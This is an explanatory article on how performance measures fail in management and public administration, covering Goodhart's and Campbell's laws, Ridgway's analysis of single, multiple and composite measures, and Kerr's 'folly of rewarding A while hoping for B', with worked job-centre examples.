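# Classifications of performance-measurement failure from management and public administration, and how they compare with the four Goodhart categories

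## What performance measures do and why their failures have been classified

Performance measurement means putting numbers on the work of a person or organisation in order to judge, pay for or steer it. Ministries measure schools and hospitals this way, and firms measure their sales staff. Since the 1950s, writers on management, economics, education and public administration have described people who reached the required figure while their work got worse. Several of these writers sorted the failures into kinds.

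A public job centre aims to help unemployed people find suitable jobs that they would not have found alone. The ministry that funds the centre cannot observe this directly, since nobody knows what a client would have done without help, so it counts the interviews that staff hold. The count is a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal that nobody can observe directly. "Indicator" means nearly the same thing. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for something not directly measurable, and adds that people often use the word loosely for any data on social conditions. If the ministry demands forty interviews a week from each adviser and ties the centre's budget to that level, forty becomes a target, a stated level of a measure to which someone has attached a reward, a penalty or a reputation.

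The ministry in this example is the measurer, meaning whoever chooses, sets, computes or interprets the measure. The centre and its advisers are the measured party. Economists call the two the principal and the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, a paper from AI safety research, call the measurer the regulator. They write the goal as a function G, which assigns a value to every possible state of a system, and the proxy as a function M on the same states. The regulator wants to choose states by G but lacks the information to do so, and therefore chooses by M.

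Something close to the example happened in an employment office. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) describes the case, which he took from Peter Blau's research on government offices. When the office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, they conducted quick, ineffective interviews. When it rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the clients who most needed the service.

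Both outcomes are measurement dysfunction, a consequence of measuring that leaves the real goal worse served than the measurer intended. The management scholar Robert Austin reserves the term for cases in which the goal ends up worse served than it would have been without measurement. Gaming is a narrower term for improving the measured result in ways that defeat the measure's purpose. It need not involve lying. An adviser who rushes her clients to raise her interview count is gaming the measure, even if she held every interview she reports.

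How much harm a measure can do depends on how the measurer uses it. Behn (2003), in *Why Measure Performance?*, points out that measuring accomplishes nothing until someone uses the data, and he lists eight uses a public manager might have for measures: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. No single measure suits all eight. If a city's fire department misses its targets, the figures may support a poor evaluation, but the city cannot tell from them alone whether to cut the department's budget, raise it or replace the chief. Behn also expects that almost any performance measure "can and will be used to evaluate" the agency it describes, whatever the reason for collecting it. Declaring a mild purpose for a measure therefore does not keep it harmless, and public managers have grounds to be wary of it.

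### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Most later writing on the subject draws on two short statements from the 1970s, which came from different fields and make different claims.

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett studied the demand for money, or how the amount of money people hold relates to their incomes and the interest rate. The relation looked stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad total, £M3, which also included interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. The Bank also concluded that if the relation was stable, it could steer the growth of money through interest rates and no longer needed direct limits on bank lending, so it dropped those limits in 1971.

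Within a couple of years the relation for £M3 had broken down. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. He thought the change of regime explained much of the growth, because banks freed from the old limits competed hard for deposits, at times offering such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. The relation for M1 held through the same years. He also noticed that demand-for-money equations performed poorly in most developed countries, and that the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the total that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

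Goodhart put that observation in a footnote to *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a central-banking blog's repost of a first-person encyclopedia entry that reads as his own, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The entry contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy cannot safely guide the new one. It also acknowledges that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the equations to some extent anyway.

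Goodhart's original claim was that a relation between two quantities fails when a government relies on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that such relations are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. On Goodhart's account, nobody was cheating. The commercial banks were competing for market share, and none of them was trying to reach a figure for £M3. The job centre differs because the ministry rewards the people who produce the number.

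Campbell was writing about evaluation research, the study of whether social programmes work, which is much closer to the job centre example. He proposed what he called "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that this use will also make the indicator more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He presented both in one sentence, and later writers usually treat them as one law. They are separate claims, because an indicator can become less informative while the work goes on much as before, and the work can deteriorate while the figures remain accurate.

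His police example, taken from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, contains both. Some American jurisdictions judged police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, which did little beyond falsifying the number. Plea bargaining was worse because it let the measure change who received what punishment. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the rate. Skolnick believed that many of these men were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

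Campbell's evidence was, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal". His nearest thing to a controlled comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census but distrusted the voting figures, even though officials took elaborate precautions to protect the vote and few to protect the census. He argued that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. The comparison is suggestive, but elections and censuses differ in many other ways. His last case, the American body count in Vietnam, is a reason not to expect too much from a better measure. The army introduced the count to replace inflated casualty estimates with something stricter and easier to check, but then began to judge battalions by it, so having bodies to count became a military goal in itself.

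It is not entirely clear whether Goodhart or Campbell came first. Goodhart's footnote dates from 1975 and Campbell's paper from 1976, but Campbell had presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first and treats their work as independent.

### How the popular wording arose

The wording that most people now know as Goodhart's law comes from a debate about accountability in British public life, some twenty years after Goodhart's original. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the published version of a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, on the spread of audit in universities: "When a measure becomes a target", she wrote, it "ceases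 to be a good measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to achieve one, the less it distinguishes between them.

McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge scientist, described this as a more succinct and more general restatement, which seems right, but it also omits important details. Goodhart specified what fails, a statistical regularity, and what makes it fail, pressure for control. The restatement leaves out what the measure was good for and how it goes bad. Further paraphrases are looser still. McIntyre himself compared the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it, and FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Goodhart's own evidence does not support that version, because statisticians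 measured M1 just as they measured £M3, and the relation for M1 survived.

In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that wider use had stretched Goodhart's law "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Garrabrant worked, announced their paper in *New paper* (2018) and said that the law "is not a single phenomenon". This is the basic reason for classifying the failures, because a manager who learns only that targets spoil measures cannot tell which measure will spoil, how soon, or what to do about it.

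### Principles of division, and four tests

Any classification needs a single basis for telling its classes apart. The main classifications of measurement failure use different bases, so each draws attention to a different part of the job centre's trouble.

V. F. Ridgway (1956) classified failures by the number of measures, distinguishing whether the ministry relies on the interview count alone, on several counts, or on a composite of them. Steven Kerr (1975) classified them by the rewarder's reasons, asking why a ministry that wants people in jobs would pay for interviews. Austin (1996) used the degree of supervision, meaning how much of an adviser's effort a manager can observe. Peter Smith (1995) listed eight unintended consequences of publishing performance data and linked them to defects in the control system. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), who studied English health care, classified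 failures by how those being measured respond to the form of the target, for example one that rises each year with the previous year's result. Manheim and Garrabrant use the mechanism by which proxy and goal diverge, and name four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

One batch of hurried interviews could fit several of these schemes without contradiction, because the schemes answer different questions. Some schemes can still be better than others at classifying failures, and four tests help to compare them.

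The first is whether the classes exclude one another. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their forms "often occur together", but forms can occur together and still be distinct, just as a patient can have two different diseases at once. The classification would be at fault if its definitions were so loose that two careful readers put the same effect under different headings.

A classification should also cover all the relevant cases, but few of these writers claim that theirs does. Garrabrant originally wrote of "(at least) four different mechanisms", and Behn calls the number of entries in his own list, which sorts purposes rather than failures, "somewhat arbitrary". When a failure fits no class, readers therefore cannot tell whether the list is incomplete or the problem has nothing to do with measurement.

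Observers may be unable to tell the classes apart, even in a scheme that is clearly defined. A police department that solves more crimes and one that records fewer complaints may report the same rise in the clearance rate. Campbell notes that under-recording is hard to check because no independent record of complaints exists. An inspector who has only the figures cannot apply even a sound distinction between real and false improvement. In Texarkana, where private contractors earned fees for raising pupils' test scores, it took an outside evaluator to discover that they were teaching the answers to specific test items. Classes that depend on motive are even harder to tell apart, since people seldom record why they chose a measure.

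The last test of a classification is whether knowing a failure's class helps in choosing a remedy. In the employment office Blau studied, counting placements instead of interviews removed the reason to rush but created a reason to pick easy clients, so the new measure didn't fix the underlying fault. If that fault was relying on one measure, the remedy would be to use several, but if it was how little of the work a supervisor can see, more counts of the visible part might change nothing. Campbell assumed, as he said many commentators did, that using several admittedly imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he added that Ridgway doubted it.

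## Single, multiple and composite measures: Ridgway's classification

Ridgway published *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, an eight-page paper, in the second issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1956. He thought quantitative measures were useful tools. But the accounting professor James Martin reports, in a summary of the same title, that Ridgway worried managers used them indiscriminately and trusted them too much because they knew too little about their effects.

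Others had noticed the problem before Ridgway. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who came to treat rules as ends in themselves, and Blau's book on government offices appeared in 1955. Ridgway went further and asked whether managers could solve the problem by using more measures or combining several into one, and he concluded that they could not.

### One measure

Ridgway's best-known example is the hurried interviewing in Blau's employment office. In his second example, investigators had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases to reach eight, and put off or ignored harder, more urgent ones. This example probably comes from Blau too, since the other office in Blau's book was a federal law-enforcement agency.

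The remaining cases come from industry. Factory managers with a monthly production quota filled the easy orders as the month ran out, regardless of which orders customers had placed first. Production managers under pressure to set monthly records neglected repairs and maintenance. Under standard costing, in which accountants compare a product's actual cost with a figure fixed in advance, managers spent much time and energy arguing over how to share out indirect costs and explaining why their actual costs differed from the standard.

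In all five cases, as Martin puts Ridgway's point, the measure motivated effort that was wasted or did harm. The cases in this first class otherwise have little in common. The interview count omits the result of the interview. The quota of eight gives an easy case the same credit as a hard one. The production record leaves out a cost that will fall in a later month, and in the standard-costing case managers worked on the figure itself. A second measure might fix some of these faults (the factory could count breakdowns as well as output), but it would not fix the investigators' quota, which needed to give extra credit for difficult cases.

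### Several measures without weights

Many writers had already recommended using several measures. The best known was Peter Drucker, who in *The Practice of Management* (1954) listed eight areas in which a business should measure itself: market standing, innovation, productivity, physical and financial resources, profitability, manager performance and development, worker performance and attitude, and public responsibility. He called this "balanced stress on objectives".

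Ridgway objected that such a list leaves the person being measured to balance the measures. Suppose a job centre counts both the interviews its advisers hold and the vacancies they obtain from local employers, but does not state how much each is worth. An adviser with a free hour has to judge whether the gain to the centre's overall performance from more interviews would outweigh the loss from fewer vacancies, and she may well not know. If her manager complains about one figure, she can relieve the pressure by taking time from the other.

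Her question is partly about what the centre is for, so information alone would not settle it. Rothstein (2008), in *Holding Accountability to Account*, a survey of performance incentives written for a conference on American schools, describes how Herbert Simon met the same difficulty in Milwaukee in 1935. School board and public works officials could not agree whether to spend spare parks money on supervising play or on maintenance, because the school board gave more weight to recreation and the public works department gave more to green space. In 1938 Simon and Clarence Ridley concluded that even precise measurements of separate goals cannot yield an overall judgement of a public service until someone assigns weights to the goals.

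People can also settle the question less innocently, by favouring whichever goal is easier to reach and count. In *Goals Gone Wild*, a short notice of a paper on goal-setting, Downes lists this among the side effects of having too many goals, and notes that quantity gains attention at the expense of quality.

The employment office that Blau studied later tried using several measures, and the result does not fit Ridgway's account well. According to Rothstein, the agency added seven indicators to the interview count, including job referrals, placements and the ratio of placements to interviews. It also forbade supervisors to base more than 40 per cent of anyone's evaluation on the numbers. Blau thought that the added indicators, together with the supervisors' own judgement, had solved the problem. Some gaming continued, however. When a factory laid off workers temporarily and was going to recall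 them automatically, case workers pretended to refer them to their old jobs, which improved the case workers' placement figures.

Campbell drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same research, stressing the neglect of difficult clients. Both readings may be right about different parts of the office's work. However, the agency had both added indicators and limited their use, so we cannot tell from this case how much each change contributed to the improvement. The limit matters for Ridgway's scheme because he classified only quantitative measures, leaving no separate class for an office that combines numbers with a supervisor's judgement.

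### A composite of several measures

A composite measure gives each component an explicit weight and then adds or averages the results. Ridgway saw an advantage in this over separate measures, because a worker under pressure on one separate measure can quietly let another slip, whereas letting a component of a composite slip lowers her overall score. Whether the score falls enough to deter her depends on the weights.

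An adviser works 40 hours a week. She can hold two interviews an hour, and she needs four hours of calling on employers to obtain one vacancy. The ministry considers a vacancy far more important than an interview, so it publishes a score that gives 16 points for a vacancy and 3 for an interview. At first she divides her week equally between the two tasks.

| How the adviser spends the week | Interviews | Vacancies | Score |
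|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours on interviews, 20 on employers | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| 32 hours on interviews, 8 on employers | 64 | 2 | 224 |
| 40 hours on interviews, none on employers | 80 | 0 | 240 |

An hour of interviewing earns 2 × 3 = 6 points and an hour with employers earns 16 ÷ 4 = 4, so each hour she moves from employers to interviewing adds 2 points. If she moves twelve hours, her score rises by 12 per cent, but the number of vacancies found falls from five to two. She can place only one client in each vacancy, so the most people she can place that week also falls from five to two.

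The weights in this scheme record how important each result is to the ministry, but they also help determine what the adviser earns for each hour of her time. She chooses work by its hourly earnings, which are the weight multiplied by the output per hour. A vacancy carries more than five times the weight of an interview but takes eight times as long, so she chooses interviews.

The ministry might raise the weight of a vacancy. If a vacancy is worth 24 points, an hour with employers earns the adviser 6, the same as an hour of interviewing, and every division of her week scores 240. At 25 points, she does best to stop interviewing altogether. A colleague who needs only three hours to find a vacancy would stop interviewing at 24, because employer visits earn him 8 points an hour. As long as each hour yields as much as the last, no pair of weights gives an adviser a reason to prefer a mixture.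 In practice, the tenth visit of the week probably yields less than the first, and then a well-chosen weight can lead her to divide her time reasonably. But the ministry would need to know how quickly the yield falls for each adviser, and it adopted a score to avoid needing that kind of detail.

Part of the fault lies in adding the measures together, which lets extra interviews make up for missing vacancies, even though one is of little use without the other in the actual work.

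Ridgway's own evidence about composites is different and thinner. Martin reports two cases. The American Institute of Management used a composite to rate and rank the managements of corporations. Ridgway mentioned no ill effects, but the Institute was an outside body and did not use the rating to control anyone's work. The US Air Force also used a composite, and the consequences there included tension, conflicts of role and value, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. The online note *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, which draws on later papers that cite Ridgway, adds apathy.

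These harms came from pressure and rivalry. Neither account gives evidence that crews focused on the components with the best return, and a single measure might have set the crews against each other just as well. The Air Force case supports Ridgway's claim that composites can do damage, but it is weak evidence that combining measures causes the damage, so the argument about weights rests on its logic rather than on this case.

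### Measures kept only for information

Ridgway wrote that measures affect motivation even when managers introduce them purely for information and attach no reward to them, because they are "probably interpreted as definitions of the important aspects of that job or activity". Austin (1996) quotes the passage in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*.

Suppose the ministry prints each adviser's interview count in a monthly bulletin and promises never to use it in appraisals. Because the ministry chose to count interviews over other things, a conscientious adviser may conclude that interviews are what head office cares about. A more suspicious colleague may expect the ministry to break its promise and start building up his count. Austin, who separates measures meant to motivate from measures meant to inform, puts more weight on the suspicion, as Behn does. A promise that everyone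 believed would reassure the suspicious adviser, but it would not correct the conscientious one, who has misread what her job is.

The evidence for Ridgway's claim is suggestive at best, so his "probably" seems about right. Rothstein notes that workers at the Hawthorne factory in the 1920s apparently stepped up their efforts when researchers studied them, although they had no stake in the findings. This shows people responding to observation, but not shifting effort from unmeasured to measured work, as Ridgway's claim requires. *An Experimental Study of Performance Information Systems* provides closer evidence from a laboratory, where groups solved simple routine problems under systems that stressed speed, few messages, few errors or voting. On the whole, the groups tried to meet whatever standard they had, and the systems had numerous unanticipated side effects. But each system combined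 reports with incentives, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of reward.

### More measures, and the balanced scorecard

If Ridgway is right, adding measures should shift the problem rather than remove it. Rothstein describes two American health-care cases that fit this prediction fairly well.

In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing how well each nursing home met 15 standards of quality, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. Its inspectors were already checking homes against about 190 standards. After publication began, homes improved on the 15 but complied less with the 190 as a whole, and inspectors issued more citations. Rothstein suggests this could happen because a nurse who spends more time turning residents in bed has less time to wash her hands. Care may have got worse overall, but we cannot tell from the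 rise in citations because nobody had weighted the 190 standards.

In the second case, the Californian health plan PacifiCare paid bonuses to groups of doctors for cancer screening, immunisation, suitable asthma prescriptions and several other practices. The groups generally improved on these but got worse at some practices that earned no bonus. Fewer patients received recommended chlamydia screening, fewer people with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations, and doctors prescribed antibiotics less appropriately. Experts had expected the improvement to spread to preventive care that earned no bonus.

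Both cases support Ridgway's conclusion more than his explanation. He said that people with several measures would struggle to trade one off against another. The nurses and doctors improved on the measured items at the same time, and the losses came in work that wasn't measured. A longer list would have caught some of those losses but made the trade-offs harder, as Soviet planners discovered when some enterprises ended up with as many as 500 indicators, too many for any manager to balance.

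The most influential case for several measures came from Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who proposed the balanced scorecard in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. It groups a firm's measures under finance, customers, internal processes, and innovation and learning. The idea is close to Drucker's, to which Ridgway had objected 36 years earlier. Kaplan and Norton compared the scorecard to the dials in an aircraft cockpit, where a pilot needs to know the fuel, air speed, altitude and bearing at once.

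The cockpit comparison answers part of Ridgway's case. A pilot reads altitude and fuel separately, and the scorecard's measures need not be combined into a composite either. A senior manager who sees all the measures together can also notice when a gain on one has come at the expense of another. The balancing is then done by someone who knows the firm's strategy rather than by a clerk who has to guess it.

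Austin objects to comparing a firm's measures to a plane's dials because the people being measured can control what the measures show. For the comparison to hold, he writes, the plane would need a crowd of tiny gremlins who work the wing flaps and fuel flow, and who also control the instruments because they fear the pilot will replace them. Such planes might sometimes fly into mountainsides while every dial showed good progress. The objection is strongest when a firm ties pay to the scorecard. The firm must then either publish the weight of each measure, which recreates the adviser's points per hour, or leave the weights unstated, so that she again has to guess how much each measure counts.

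Neither the nursing-home list nor PacifiCare's bonus scheme was a balanced scorecard, so their results are only indirect evidence against balanced scorecards. Personnel researchers had a similar long-running dispute. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) suggests that separate criteria may be preferable to a composite when the dimensions of a job are somewhat independent. This is sensible advice for describing performance, but it does not cover how a manager should reward it.

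The kind of job may matter more than the number of measures. According to a National Academies review that cites Blau, numerical appraisal is compatible with stable, simple jobs whose goals an employer can specify and whose performance a supervisor can easily observe. In complex jobs with several ambiguous goals, the review warns, employees may ignore important parts of the work or distort information about it. An employment adviser's job is complex in this way whether her manager uses one count, seven counts or a weighted total, and Ridgway's classes don't distinguish such jobs from simple ones.

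## Why organisations reward the wrong behaviour: Kerr's folly

Ridgway described what happens after a manager chooses a measure. In a 1975 article for the *Academy of Management Journal*, the management professor Steven Kerr asked why organisations reward the wrong behaviour. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) makes the same argument with some changes to the evidence.

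Kerr argues that people look for signs of which activities their organisation rewards, then do those activities, or pretend to, and often neglect nearly everything else. How far they go depends on how attractive they find the reward. An organisation that hopes for B but rewards A should therefore expect A. The job centre hopes to place clients in suitable jobs (B) but rewards interviews (A), so an adviser who fills her week with interviews is responding sensibly to her employer.

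In the strong form of the folly that Kerr stated, organisations reward behaviour they want to discourage and don't reward the behaviour they want. Only some of his cases fit that description. In others, the rewarded behaviour is good but takes time away from the behaviour the organisation hopes for, as interviews do. An organisation can stop rewarding behaviour it dislikes, but a university that stopped rewarding research would discourage work it also values.

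### Soldiers, professors and doctors

Kerr compared American soldiers in the Second World War with those in Vietnam. In both wars the army hoped for obedience in combat (B), while most soldiers at the front wanted to get home alive. In the Second World War they went home when their side won, so Kerr argued that obeying orders served their own interest. In Vietnam a soldier went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war. If he refused an order, his superiors were more likely to assume he was tired and send him for rest than to punish him, so the army in effect rewarded disobedience (A).

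The comparison doesn't fully explain why soldiers obeyed orders in the Second World War. One soldier's obedience makes almost no difference to when a world war ends, but it may well get him killed. A purely self-interested soldier would have let others do the fighting and still gone home in 1945. Something else must have kept him fighting, perhaps loyalty to his unit or fear of a court martial, and the two wars may have differed in those respects too. The case also involves no performance measure, only a rule about when soldiers go home, so Kerr's subject is wider than measurement.

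In universities, the hoped-for behaviour (B) is good teaching and the rewarded behaviour (A) is research. Teaching awards are few and bring little money, and universities rarely punish poor teaching. Publications also help a professor get a job elsewhere, whereas teaching is harder to document. Similarly, society hopes students will gain knowledge but rewards them for grades. Kerr was not surprised that some students bought term papers or plagiarised.

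In medicine, the behaviour hoped for (B) is an accurate diagnosis, and the behaviour rewarded (A) is calling a patient sick when in doubt. A doctor who sends a sick person home risks guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit, while one who treats a healthy person runs less risk and may gain a steady customer. The 1975 article supported this with a review of 14,867 X-ray films read for signs of tuberculosis. The readers wrongly reported the disease in 1,216 films and missed 24 active cases, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

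A ratio like that can arise without any bias when a disease is rare. Suppose one film in a hundred came from a patient with tuberculosis, and readers misjudged 8 per cent of the films from each group, healthy and diseased. They would wrongly report the disease about 1,180 times and miss it about 12 times, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. Kerr needed the error rate in each group to show that doctors lean towards finding illness, and he needed to compare doctors working under different rewards to show that rewards were the cause.

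The 1995 version drops the X-ray figures and adds a case from Broward County, Florida, where courts appointed experts to judge whether elderly or disabled people were competent. Psychiatrists earned $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Court-appointed lawyers earned $325 if the client lost and $175 if the client won. Of the 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 (95 per cent) ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees were a bad idea, but the rate might have been as high without them if people mostly start such proceedings when the case is clear. Kerr gives no comparison figure from a county that paid the same fee for either verdict.

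### An insurer and a manufacturer

Kerr also described two companies. The first was the group health claims division of a large insurer in the eastern United States, which wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately (B). It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders were less likely to complain about being overpaid than underpaid, so the count favoured generous payment (A). Doctors' statements often did not make clear which of two operations the patient had had. Writing to ask would have taken time, and the firm also tracked the share of claims that clerks paid within two days. New clerks in several sections soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

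The firm's annual pay rises, however, rewarded attendance more than excellent work. At most two people in each section could earn an "outstanding" rating and a 5 per cent rise. Nearly everyone else received 4 per cent, and a clerk guilty of gross negligence still received 3. But anyone who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole rise, so acceptable attendance was worth four or five percentage points and excellent work only one. The attendance rule could also encourage longer absences, because the firm counted occasions rather than days. A clerk close to her third absence could avoid it by extending her second until the first was more than six months old.

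Kerr interpreted these pay rises differently in the two versions. In 1975 he thought they partly offset the problem, because clerks with so little to gain took less notice of the pay-it-out rule. In 1995 he wrote that they made the situation "even worse", yet he still reported that clerks tended to ignore the rule. The 1975 interpretation fits his account better. He gives no count of overpaid claims, so readers have to trust him that overpayment was common.

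Kerr's only systematic data came from the manufacturer, a Midwestern maker of industrial goods that appears only in the 1975 article. Its managers complained that junior staff were too cautious and too eager to please. Kerr interviewed many employees and gave an anonymous questionnaire to everyone at work on the day of the survey, at sites in the United States and Canada. The questionnaire asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much approval or disapproval they would expect for various actions.

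In one division, between 31 and 37 per cent of the roughly 300 respondents below the senior grades expected approval for agreeing with the boss, going along with the majority or staying on everyone's good side. Those in the lowest grades were about as likely to expect approval as disapproval for playing safe. Only people in the senior grades clearly expected rewards for the behaviour that top management said it wanted.

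The survey is reasonable evidence that many junior staff thought caution and flattery were rewarded. It does not show that those who thought so behaved differently from their colleagues, because Kerr measured expectations and relied on managers' complaints for evidence of behaviour. The junior staff might also have misread their managers, in which case the reward system was sound and the firm had explained it badly. Kerr did not seem to put much weight on the survey. He recalled in 1995 that he had added data, "the great academic cure-all", as a compromise with reviewers who disliked the article's tone. Most of his evidence consists of examples, which show that the pattern can occur in very different settings, but not how often it occurs or how much of people's behaviour it explains.

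### Four reasons for rewarding the wrong thing

Kerr suggested four general causes, and claimed only that they "may be pertinent":

- **Fascination with an "objective" criterion.** Managers look for simple standards that they can count. Kerr thought this could work in highly predictable parts of an organisation. Elsewhere he expected goal displacement, in which people come to pursue a means as if it were the end. A ministry might choose interviews because nobody can dispute how many took place.
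- **Overemphasis on highly visible behaviour.** A publication is easier to point to than a good lecture, and a basket is easier to notice than the pass that led to it. Economists later built formal models of how people divide their effort when a supervisor sees only part of it.
- **Hypocrisy.** The rewarder may be getting what it wants, whatever it says. In many American jurisdictions, Kerr wrote, defence lawyers largely funded judges' campaigns, while the law barred prosecutors from contributing. The judges still promised to be tough on crime.
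- **Emphasis on morality or equity rather than efficiency.** Fixed tours of duty spread the risks of war more fairly, and a government may value that above the obedience it could get by keeping soldiers until victory. Kerr also put the Americans with Disabilities Act under this heading, with no evidence that it rewarded inefficiency.

This list differs from Ridgway's because it classifies the rewarder's reasons. Some people in Kerr's cases cheat, such as the students who buy term papers, but an organisation can reward the wrong behaviour even when everyone is honest. A claims clerk who pays the larger of two possible benefits may not be breaking any rule, and a professor who publishes is doing what the university pays for.

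The four reasons also call for different responses. A manager who is too fond of numbers could rely more on judgement, and one who rewards only visible work could look more closely at the rest of the job. A better measure would not fix hypocrisy, because the rewarder does not want B, and where the reason is fairness, there may be nothing to correct.

Telling the reasons apart is harder. Publications are both easy to count and easy to see, so Kerr's university case fits two headings. A ministry that counts interviews to impress parliament would presumably give the same explanation as one that believes in the count, and Kerr does not say how an outsider could tell the two ministries apart. His list also leaves out measurers' technical mistakes, such as choosing a biased sample.

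### The 1995 revision and the executives' answers

In 1995 Kerr dropped a passage about a case similar to the job centre. Some American states had paid for vocational rehabilitation according to the number of people placed in any job for at least 60 days. Agencies put clients into unsuitable jobs for about two months and then "rehabilitated" them again by placing them in another.

Kerr added a complaint about American whistleblowers, who could collect up to 30 per cent of the amount of a fraud. He argued that this gave them a reason to let the fraud grow before reporting it. He also added a table of common management follies. Firms hope for teamwork but reward individual effort, and they hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. They also hope to hear bad news early but reward good news, whether or not it is true.

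The journal that published the revision also polled its advisory panel of executives. Ninety per cent of those who replied said the folly was still prevalent in corporate America, and more than half called it widespread in their own companies. They blamed old habits of thinking about rewards, the lack of an overall view of performance, and pressure for short-term results. An informal poll of one journal's advisers cannot establish how common the folly is, but it suggests that senior managers recognised it and had not removed it.

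Kerr also doubted that the article told readers much they did not know, since parents already let one child cut the cake and the other choose the first slice. In *Organizational Rewards*, he predicts that readers will agree with his principles and then find that their own organisations do not follow them. If he is right, explaining the folly to managers again will probably not change much.

### Do rewards govern behaviour?

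Kerr acknowledged that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about doing a good job without any formal reward. In such cases, he wrote, the rewarder is "only a fortunate bystander", because the reward system did not produce the behaviour.

A bigger difficulty is that Kerr uses "reward" loosely. In the medical case, the penalties for missing an illness include guilt and embarrassment as well as lawsuits. If guilt counts, a professor's shame at giving a bad lecture should count too, which would mean that poor teaching is punished after all. With a definition this wide, an observer can always find some reward for whatever people did. The argument is testable only if someone lists the rewards first and then predicts the behaviour.

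Boettger and Greer answered Kerr in 1994 with *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. One possible defence of the practice in universities is that if most professors enjoy teaching and would do it fairly well anyway, a university might sensibly spend its rewards on research. This defence depends on how many professors are like that, and Kerr's case includes no data on that number.

Other writers have questioned the remedy. Governing's *Teams, Individuals and Rewards* reduces Kerr's lesson to the rule that if you want B, you should reward B. Under that rule, a firm that wants teamwork would pay for the team's results instead of each person's. Merriman (2011), in *Challenges of Team Rewards*, revisits her own article about the folly of rewarding team performance while hoping for teamwork, and warns that reward systems are easy to get wrong. One reason, which Kerr's account of the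 Second World War leaves out, is that when everyone shares the reward, each member can leave the work to the others.

Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, objects that later writers who took up Kerr's advice increasingly reduced the reward system to incentive pay, and treated measuring and paying for a behaviour as enough to obtain it. Manzoni argues that firms have other ways to shape behaviour and that rewards always involve some subjective judgement. On this view, intense use of incentives may also be self-fulfilling, because an employer who assumes that staff work only for bonuses may end up with staff who do. Incentive pay did become more common, with the share of companies that had at least one plan tying pay to performance rising from 51 per cent in 1991 to 77 per cent in 2003, according to a survey by the consultancy Hewitt Associates cited by Stanford Graduate School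 of Business (2007).

Alfie Kohn, a critic of incentive plans, went further in 1993. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary, he argued that rewards damage cooperation and discourage risk-taking, and that withholding an expected reward feels the same as punishment. If so, moving the reward from A to the desired behaviour, B, would not be enough, because rewarding B could also do harm.

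Chr. Michelsen Institute's *Rethinking worker motivation* (2026) gives this view some support. It summarises a large online experiment in which bonuses for top performers reduced workers' productivity and motivation. Negative feedback did the same, and positive feedback had no measurable effect. Workers who were discouraged by the competition were more likely to quit early. The experiment did not test Kerr's folly, because the employer rewarded the output it wanted, but it does count against the simple rule that an organisation gets more of whatever it rewards. Kerr could reply that a prize attracts only those with a chance of winning it. That would explain why the others ignored the bonus, but not why productivity fell. The result concerns contests among online workers, so it may not apply to a flat payment for each client placed in a job.

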